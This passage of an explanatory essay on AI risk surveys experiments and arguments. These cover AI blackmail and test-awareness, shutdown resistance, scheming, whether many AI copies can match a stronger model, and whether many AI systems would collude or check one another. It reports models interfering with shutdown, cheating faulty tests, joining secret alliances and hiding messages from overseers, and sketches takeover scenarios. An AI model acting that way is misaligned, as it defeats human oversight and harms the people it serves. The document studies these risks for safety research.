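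Anthropic also acknowledged that its scenarios were contrived. Artificial tests can produce bad behaviour, but they can also hide it. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Newer models recognise tests more often. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour outside tests when the model suspects it is being tested.

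### Experiments on shutdown and resources

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a test much closer to Omohundro's chess robot. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down, which would leave the work unfinished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of the 13 models tested sometimes interfered with the shutdown, over more than 100,000 runs in total. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97% of runs.

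But the models had been given conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the test and told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 then stopped resisting. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some models still resisted, though how often depended heavily on the wording. Most of this behaviour looks like a mistake about which instruction matters more. A system that disables its off switch by mistake is still dangerous, but clearer instructions and better training should help.

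Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) studied AI agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive. When energy was plentiful, the agents often shared it and reproduced. When it was very scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from across a deadly zone, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%. The models may have been playing the game as they thought a player should, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they would value their own survival elsewhere.

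*Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), by Mia Hopman and colleagues, tested agents on more realistic jobs. The agents had opportunities to protect themselves, acquire resources or preserve their goals, and the researchers varied how much the agents stood to gain. They found very little scheming, even when the incentives were strong, and concluded that this probably wasn't because the agents were aware of being tested. Instructions designed to make the agents intensely goal-directed produced high rates of scheming, but the instructions that companies use in real products rarely did.

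Even the agents that schemed were inconsistent. Removing a single tool cut the scheming rate in one setting from 59% to 3%, and closer oversight sometimes increased it. A system weighing its chances should usually become more cautious when people watch it more closely. These agents seem to have been responding to details of the prompt more than carrying out a stable plan.

The experiments show that an AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to resist replacement or shutdown. Models that failed at many ordinary office tasks resisted, sometimes in most runs. But the behaviour disappears easily, and there is only weak evidence that present models have a lasting goal for which they would seek power.

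### Evidence that would settle the question

A better experiment would vary the two numbers in Carlsmith's test separately. Researchers could give an agent a long task and an opportunity to take control of something it needs. They could raise its chance of success from 1% to 50% while keeping the value of complying fixed, then vary the value of complying while keeping the chance of success fixed. An agent that was calculating its advantage would start trying to take control at about the point where its chance of success exceeded the value of complying. One that was imitating a story would respond more to the wording than to the numbers, and one with firm objections would refuse however good its chances were.

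The researchers would need to repeat this with models of increasing ability from the same family. If more capable models followed the numbers more closely, that would support Omohundro and Bostrom. If they refused more consistently, even with no sign that they were being tested, that would support Thorstad. It would also help to use goals that models acquired in training, because a goal from a prompt may last only as long as the conversation.

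Developers could look for the more modest kind of power-seeking in their records of agents at work. They could measure how often agents ask for or take more computing power, money or access than their tasks require, and whether this becomes more common as models improve. They could also check whether agents give the extra resources back when the task is finished, since an agent that took them only for the task would have no reason to keep them.

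## How far can numbers make up for ability?

If a large group of human-level AI systems had a reason to seize power, their chances of success would depend partly on how far numbers can make up for a lack of ability. A big enough group of mediocre minds is almost infallible at some kinds of work, but there are other kinds at which a million minds do little better than a hundred.

### Votes and shared mistakes

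The most encouraging result for crowds is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance, p, of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that the majority is right is:

sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If p is more than one half, this chance approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

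The theorem also implies that adding people makes a majority vote less reliable when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right only about 2% of the time. Hard questions are often like this, because most people fall for the same tempting answer. For example, most expert Go players would probably have voted against AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol.

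Crowds also do worse than the theorem suggests when their members make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 30% of questions everyone holds the same opinion, perhaps because they all read the same textbook, and that this opinion is right 60% of the time. On the other 70%, they judge independently. However large the group, its accuracy can never pass:

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60% = 88%

| Voters, each right 60% of the time | Majority right if all judge independently | Majority right if all share one opinion on 30% of questions |
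|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 87% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 88% |

A single adviser who was right 90% of the time would do better than any number of these people. Copies of one AI model may share even more opinions, since they all learned from the same data. Asking a model the same question many times helps remove random errors but not misconceptions.

A crowd does much better when it can check its answers, as with formal proofs. If each copy of a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a certain proof, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. But more copies won't help if the proof needs an idea that the model never has.

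### Steps that have to wait

Numbers also help less when some steps of a job have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here n is the number of workers and s is the share of the work that they have to do in sequence. If s is a tenth, ten workers finish about 5 times as fast as one, a hundred about 9 times as fast, and a thousand about 9.9 times as fast. Even a million workers can't quite reach 10 times, because if one worker would need 100 days, the sequential steps alone take ten.

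Faster workers can get past this limit, because they shorten the sequential steps too. Ten workers who each think 20 times as fast as a person would finish the 100-day job in just under a day, while a million workers at human speed would need ten days.

Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent coordinating, so real groups do worse than it predicts. If everyone has to communicate with everyone else, a group of ten has 45 pairs of people who need to talk, and a group of a thousand has almost 500,000.

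### Evidence from groups of people

Psychologists disagree about whether a group's performance depends more on its members' ability or on how they work together. The dispute began with the "collective intelligence factor" that Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010, after testing 192 small groups on a range of tasks. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, this single factor accounted for about 43% of the differences in the groups' scores. It also predicted groups' performance on two further tasks, with correlations of 0.52 for a computer game of checkers and 0.28 for architectural design. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only about 0.15.

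Later analyses by the same circle of researchers support the factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found that how a group collaborated was about twice as important as its members' skill for predicting its collective intelligence, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalyzed the 22 studies and found that three narrower factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fit the data well.

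Other researchers have had much less success reproducing the factor. *High-performing teams* reports that in Bates and Gupta's rival study, the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples of groups and found that attempts to reproduce the factor always succeeded when Woolley or her co-authors were involved, and always failed at least partly when they were not. About 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the effects they were looking for.

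Rowe and colleagues also calculated that the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, close to the 0.28 that earlier reviews had found for members' average IQ. But in the few studies of the factor that also measured IQ, IQ had a correlation of only 0.06, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side.

Both sides' studies have a more basic limitation on the question of numbers. They compare groups of at most six members with one another, and don't measure how much a group gains by growing or whether it does better than its best member would alone.

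We can learn more about large groups from Kasparov's 1999 game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. Four young chess stars recommended moves before each vote. One of them, Irina Krush, kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the players' online forum, so that people didn't have to repeat one another's analysis. Stronger players began to send her their ideas. On the 18th move, the other three advisers recommended moving a knight, but Krush and the forum preferred a pawn move that the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had found. The pawn move won the vote by 43% to 35%. The crowd followed Krush's recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

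Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online crowd that lacked this help. The difference suggests that organisation mattered far more than the number of voters. In 1999, a handful of masters and a few dozen amateurs with chess software did much of the analysis, so the working group was much smaller than 50,000. The group also relied heavily on Krush's judgement. On the 54th move, the crowd followed her into a losing pawn advance, although another adviser had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw. The game may still understate what the crowd could do, because Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had been reading the forum.

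### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can study group size much more easily with AI, because they can add workers of exactly equal ability. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared single agents with small teams that had the same total computing budget. The study covered nine models, six sets of tasks and four kinds of team. Depending on the kind of team, the agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or reported to a coordinator but also had some direct discussion.

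Teams did best at financial analysis, where a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third assessed a firm's operations. Teams did worst at making items in the video game Minecraft, where the score fell from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The agents in the team used much of their budget on messages to one another.

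Across all the tasks, the teams did about as well as single agents on average. Using a team tended not to help once one agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks alone. This is only a rough pattern, since the statistical model behind it explained just 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it.

The equal budget matters because a developer with spare chips can give a team more computing power than a single agent could use. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Anthropic's research tool, in which a team of agents scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI expects large gains only when a task splits into parts that need little shared information. It believes most economically important tasks split this way, but acknowledges that nobody has established the true share.

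Much larger teams can run into a different problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used up to 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal mathematics and speeding up programs for graphics chips. All the agents used the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and each worked for 12 hours. A program scored every attempt, and only the best score counted.

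The researchers compared 100 agents working alone with ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared their findings on a forum. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. On four tasks, the researchers also tried putting all 100 agents in one team. On each of these, the ten small teams beat the single team by 8% to 30%, and the single team did worse with 100 members than with 64.

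Their explanation uses the same mathematics as Miles's model of choosing the best of many ideas:

expected best score = μ + σ × m(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation, and m(N) grows slowly with the number of attempts, N, as in Miles's model. In a task of classifying items in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

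| Use of 100 agents | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 100 lone agents | 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92 |

By this formula, matching the ten teams would take roughly 1,700 lone agents. Cooperation makes each attempt better, and keeping the teams separate gives several different attempts to choose from. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from variety.

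Larger teams may also settle too quickly on one approach. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas through a small team, but in a large one it can leave everybody working on the same idea, like Condorcet's voters who all read the same textbook. The evidence on very large teams is thin, though. Wang and colleagues ran each size only one to five times, and in the largest teams the forum's index showed only unread and newest posts, which may have made cooperation harder.

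Extra workers can also save time without improving the result. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, gave teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers the same total number of tokens. On a task to speed up a program, all four teams reached almost the same quality, but 15 workers took 14.8 hours and one took 98.1. On four larger software projects, 15 workers finished about 7.3 times as fast on average, but quality was highest with one, three or seven workers, depending on the project.

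Amdahl's law would give similar speed-ups if the workers had to do about 8% or 9% of the work in sequence. If so, no number of workers could finish these jobs more than about 11 to 13 times as fast as one worker could. This is a rough inference from very few runs, and better organisation might raise the limit.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Financial analysis | Team with a coordinator against one agent | 81% better |
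| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Finding information on websites | Team that debates against one agent | 9% better |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Fixing faults in software | Four kinds of team against one agent | 2% to 15% worse |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Making items in Minecraft | Four kinds of team against one agent | 39% to 70% worse |
| Wang and colleagues | Formal mathematics | Ten teams of ten against 100 lone agents | 54.8 points against 19.0 |
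| Zhang and colleagues | Speeding up a program | 15 workers against one | Same quality, 6.6 times as fast |
| Zhang and colleagues | Writing a compiler | 15 workers against one | 89.6 points against 97.3 |

Adding workers helps most when they can investigate separate parts of a task at once, or when an automatic check can pick out the best of many attempts, and least when each step changes what the next one should be. Coordination can use up the gains in either case. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents that build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and that larger teams were less efficient.

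Researchers don't yet know the best way to organise such teams. Wang and colleagues found that a manager made teams worse, because the workers had to wait for it and could share findings only through it. But when Zhang and colleagues removed a coordinator's assignments to its workers, progress over the next stretch of work fell by 10% to 84%. Their coordinator saw a summary of every result and used less than 0.6% of the tokens. The manager and the coordinator did different jobs, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that a group's ability depends on the details of how it is organised.

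### How many copies a better model is worth

Two of these experiments allow a rough estimate of how many extra copies it takes to make up for a weaker model. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built a system at Meta that competes in machine-learning contests. They measured its percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entrants it beat. After running 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents for up to 72 hours, they fitted a formula:

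P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here P is the percentile rank, N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. The formula fits the results closely. For a 24-hour run, it gives ranks of about 57 for one agent and 74 for eight, and the actual ranks were 57 and 72. If the same curve continued, a thousand agents would reach 87 and a million would reach 92.

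The figure for a million agents is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the eight in the experiment. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose a formula that approaches 100 as the number of agents increases, so it can't reveal any lower ceiling. But the logarithm shows how quickly the benefit of extra agents shrinks.

Replacing Gemini 3.0 with the newer Gemini 3.1 raised eight agents' rank after 24 hours from 71.8 to 81.5. According to the formula, reaching 81.5 with the older model would take about 66 agents, roughly eight times as many.

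Adding agents also helped little unless they shared what they learned. Eight agents that each started from scratch reached 65.2 after 72 hours, barely more than the 63.5 that a single agent reached by building on its own earlier work. Eight that built on one another's solutions reached 76.0.

Wang and colleagues compared their small model with a much stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol, at equal cost. In the formal mathematics task, they could run eight teams of ten agents using the weaker model for the price of five agents using the stronger one. The teams' best score was 52.0, against 47.9 for the stronger model. Teams using the weaker model won on four of the eight tasks compared this way.

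So numbers can make up for ability when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, at least if the gap between the models is modest. The gap between a human-level system and a superintelligence would be far larger, and these experiments can't show whether any number of copies would close it, particularly for problems with no automatic check.

### Trammell's argument about automated research

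The most important use of a large AI workforce might be research on AI itself, because it could turn numbers into ability. If a million human-level AI researchers developed a superintelligence, their numbers would no longer have to make up for their limited ability. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents an economic model of how this research could speed up. It identifies two feedback loops that could offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas: advances in one field help research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research.

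The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that such models leave out a limit on how much research can be done in parallel. He points out that twice as many factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same thing have achieved little more than one. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

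Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator might let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this "parallelization technology", a term he also uses for software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

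In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. For example, if current tools let 10,000 researchers work productively on a problem, a million would make no faster progress. What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly those tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the effective amount of research grows, the usual models still hold, and progress can accelerate explosively.
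- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the amount of research, progress still accelerates explosively, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress won't keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been a bigger obstacle than a shortage of ways to use them, but past populations of researchers never grew as fast as a population of AI copies could. He also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, which might raise the limit on how many can work together in one large jump but wouldn't remove it.

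Some of the delay comes from experiments. Some of the calculations in training a model depend on the results of earlier ones, so more chips let researchers train more models at once without finishing any one of them sooner. Researchers also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store or test.

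Trammell also worries that copies share their biases, which could hold back copies of Claude Fable 5 even if each were as clever as Einstein. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein spent years resisting the theory's reliance on chance, which Bohr defended, and a hundred Einsteins would have had nobody to argue Bohr's side. But Trammell expects this weakness to be temporary, because developers can alter artificial networks much more freely than human brains and could eventually build teams more varied than any human one.

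The experiments with AI teams give his argument some support. The single team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten with the same ability and computing power, so how the agents were organised limited what they could achieve. Simply dividing them into teams helped a lot, which also suggests that the tools could improve quickly.

### Catastrophes that need work and catastrophes that need insight

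Almost all the work involved in a gradual loss of control can be divided among many AI systems. Each system has to do one ordinary job well enough for someone to give it that job, and none needs an exceptional idea. More copies would therefore bring loss of control closer even if they never became more intelligent.

The work behind the economic growth in Karnofsky's scenario is also mostly divisible. Hundreds of millions of copies could write software, run businesses and earn money separately. Building chip factories and power stations involves more steps that have to be done in order, so extra copies would speed it up less.

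Some ways to cause mass casualties depend heavily on search. One example is looking for flaws in software, because many agents can examine different programs and it is often easy to check whether a flaw is real. Defenders can divide the same work, so the outcome would depend on who had more copies and who acted first. One of the 12 tasks Wang and colleagues used was in cybersecurity, and on it the best of ten teams scored 17% higher than the best of 100 lone agents. They warn that safety tests of single agents may therefore underestimate what teams can do. Numbers would help less with a weapon that required new science, since developing it might depend on a few hard insights and on physical experiments that take time however many researchers there are.

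Extra copies probably help least with planning a takeover, because the systems couldn't test their plan without making the attempt. If the copies shared a mistaken belief about their chances, asking all of them would only make the plan look safer than it was. This makes a failed attempt more likely, though even a failed attempt by a very large group could do great harm. A group with a big enough advantage in production and resources might also succeed with a merely competent plan.

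A large workforce could speed up AI research enormously if progress comes mainly from running many small experiments. The same workforce might help much less if progress depends on long training runs, or on a few ideas that human-level researchers rarely have.

Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see when extra agents began to repeat work or get in one another's way, and how far better coordination tools postponed that point.

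Researchers should test several models of different strengths to find how many copies of each weaker model match one copy of the strongest. They should use some problems with an automatic check and others, such as choosing a long-term research plan, where the agents don't learn whether they were right until the end. Some teams should mix models from different developers, to show how much of any limit on team performance comes from shared biases. If enough copies of the weaker models could match the strongest on both kinds of problem, limiting each model's capability would provide little protection without also limiting computing power. If adding copies stopped helping while the weaker teams were still well below the strongest model on the problems without a check, that would be good evidence that some plans need a more capable mind, however many weaker ones are available.

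## Would many AI systems act together, and is a group safer than one system?

Even if enough copies of an ordinary AI could do the work of a superintelligence, they could take over only by working together. Many people expect they wouldn't, because different companies and governments will own AI systems and give them different goals. If some systems turned against people, others would have reasons to stop them. This balance-of-power argument is the main case for thinking that many AI systems would be safer than one.

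### Rival systems as a check on one another

The argument has precedents in human history. Other European states kept joining forces against Napoleon until they beat him. Similarly, an AI that began stealing from a company's customers would face the AI systems of banks, police forces and rival companies. An AI no stronger than its rivals also has a selfish reason to support the law, because the law protects it from them.

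Karnofsky considers this argument in Cold Takes and thinks it fails if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with people's. Suppose three equal blocs of AI systems control 60% of the world's economic and military power, and people directly control the other 40%. If one bloc rebels and the others side with people, it has 20% against 80%, but if all three rebel together, they have 60% against 40%. A balance of power among AI systems therefore protects people only if enough of those systems take people's side.

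A group of AI systems might not be safer than one if its members have more in common with one another than with people. They will probably also have better tools for cooperating with one another than with people. Human states and companies restrain one another, but this gives chimpanzees no say in what people do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that AI systems might likewise respect checks and balances among themselves while ruling people as a government rules subjects it has little need of. The post is partly a reply to Yudkowsky, who argues that many equally powerful AI systems with different goals wouldn't save us, because they could cooperate well enough to act as one. It says that the truth probably lies somewhere between these two possibilities, and that not knowing where is frightening.

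One commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that AI systems with different owners could trust one another. Companies would use AI to watch their AI workers, and most ways for AI systems to prove their intentions to one another would also help the companies watch them. If rebel AI systems recruited by email, an overseer could pose as one and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that this assumed reliable methods for making an AI do what its owner wants, which nobody should take for granted. The commenter answered that the argument assumed only that the more easily AI systems can trust one another, the more easily people can check them. That seems right, though the connection may be loose.

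An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that such infiltration could work, at least for now. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Its stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, so future conspirators may be harder to fool.

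### Shared errors and shared plans

Copies of one model seem the most likely to act together, since they have the same training, and they do behave alike. Anthropic found that when 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get ahead by flooding it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

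Those agents shared an error, but they had no shared plan, and each made things worse for the others. To carry out a plan together, they would have to aim for the same outcome and expect one another to help bring it about. Copies can easily aim for different outcomes. If two copies each try to make their own user's shop the most successful in town, they have the same kind of goal, but only one of them can achieve it. If both were trying to increase the number of shops in town, either one's success would advance the other's goal.

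Copies of the same model can become rivals when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model it tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, and asked a person to decide. This is encouraging about the risk of wars between AI systems, but it weakens the case for relying on rivalry between them to protect people.

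Copies may also coordinate without talking, because each can predict the others from what it would do itself. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. But similarity doesn't always help. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once, which lowered their rewards.

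### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when shops fix prices.

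Two versions of GPT-3.5 failed to coordinate in a driving simulation. One had learned the American convention of moving right to let an ambulance pass, and the other had learned an Indian convention of moving left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, but the two trained models together failed in 31, even though each correctly followed the convention it had learned.

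Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but warn that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. Today's agents still coordinate badly on large projects. When Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, agents using the older models kept making changes that clashed. Most of the newer models avoided this by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Every team's game was poor. Agents like these would probably struggle with a large conspiracy too, but whatever helps them build games together is likely to help them conspire.

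### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without agreeing on anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests used to check their code was faulty and failed every correct solution. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

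Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. The table gives its results from several of them.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
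| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, so they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

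Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

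These agents copied a teammate's way of cheating on a test that they couldn't pass honestly, and nothing suggests that they shared an aim hostile to people. Whether they kept cheating depended on what they remembered. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

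Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may be very different in ordinary work. The results are much better evidence that a group of AI systems can go wrong without conspiring, which is enough to cause an accident or a gradual loss of control, than they are that AI systems will conspire in the future, for which they are weak evidence.

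### Agents that refuse, warn and report

Some agents resisted. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Warnings from honest agents also helped a lot if they came before the system accepted the cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning, and 2 when two teammates did. Honest agents also need some way to act on what they find. Vaid mentions a case study of AI research teams by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported a cheat to the group but could not stop it from spreading.

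Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would join a secret alliance. They offered players in two games a private channel or secret hints, which they openly described as unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. An alliance also needed the partner's consent, so one refusal could prevent it. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, so only 3% of its offers led to an alliance.

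The refusals depended heavily on wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the private channel neutrally, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen 58% of the time. Claude had also refused fair tools that were available to every player, so its original refusals may have had little to do with fairness. Models may also treat tricks as part of a game, especially when the game is about bluffing, as one of the two was.

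Bad habits that agents form together can be hard to break. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work and told them not to approve anything without reading the complete log. The logs were far too long to send through the channel between them, and the reward favoured approving good work, so the agents learned to approve work without reading the full log. Cahyono calls this collusion, although it also resembles two colleagues ignoring an impractical rule. The table shows how often both agents broke the rule after he changed something.

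| Change after the habit had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Agents lose points for breaking the rule, and a message explains why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, and the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memories, and the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

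Without a reward, the new agent always refused to break the rule, but its experienced partner still broke it in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the habit often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it appeared within five episodes in 15 of 30 pairs that kept one experienced agent, but in only 2 of 15 pairs of new agents.

The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, the agents read them and approved only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. The experienced agents kept breaking the rule when they worked with a new partner. This suggests that they shared a habit rather than loyalty to each other, and a takeover would need something much closer to loyalty.

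### A group compared with a single system

Whether a group of AI systems is more dangerous than a single AI is a separate question from whether its members would conspire. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo compares a group with a single AI that is equally good at intellectual work, especially difficult work such as research and strategy. He considers how easily people could understand and retrain each one, how easily each could reorganise itself, and how strongly each would pursue goals.

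A group of AIs may be easier to understand than a single AI because its members have to send one another messages, which people can read if they are in ordinary language. The parts of a single AI may exchange information in a form that only they can use. Ngo suggests that limiting how much the members can send might make a group even easier to understand. A commenter replied that a tight limit would encourage them to compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. Agents might also hide messages inside innocent-looking text. Many single models now write out their reasoning too, although it can leave out the real causes of their behaviour. The group's advantage therefore depends on its members having no reason to hide what they are doing.

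A group's flexibility helps the people in charge, who can cut the connection between two agents or add a reviewer without rebuilding the agents. But if the group can also reorganise itself, it may work quite differently a week after passing a safety test. Current agents don't seem to gain much from reorganisation. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, neither assigning fixed roles nor making one agent chief executive made much difference.

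A single AI is probably easier to retrain than a group, since developers can reward it directly for pursuing a new goal. In a group, they may not know which member deserves the credit. Ngo describes how an agent that starts learning a new skill can get in its teammates' way, which lowers the reward and teaches it to stop trying. Developers who own all the copies of a model can avoid some of these problems by retraining it once and replacing every copy. That wouldn't help if the copies belonged to different companies, or if the new copies inherited memories like those that sustained the habit in Cahyono's experiment. Epoch AI expects developers to start training agents to work together instead of relying on prompts. Better training methods could make groups easier to correct, but might also help agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

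Ngo thinks a group would probably pursue goals less strongly than a single AI because its members could have conflicting aims. But competition between members could make the whole group more dangerous, as competition between companies has made people more dangerous to chimpanzees. The rules connecting the members also matter. In simulations by Jørgensen and colleagues, countries acted like single agents under some voting rules but not others. In the comments on his post, Ngo explained that strong goal-directedness is an important part of the main argument for danger, so less of it should reduce the risk, all else being equal. A commenter replied that a less goal-directed AI isn't necessarily safer, since only a few designs may be safe and some of those may be strongly goal-directed.

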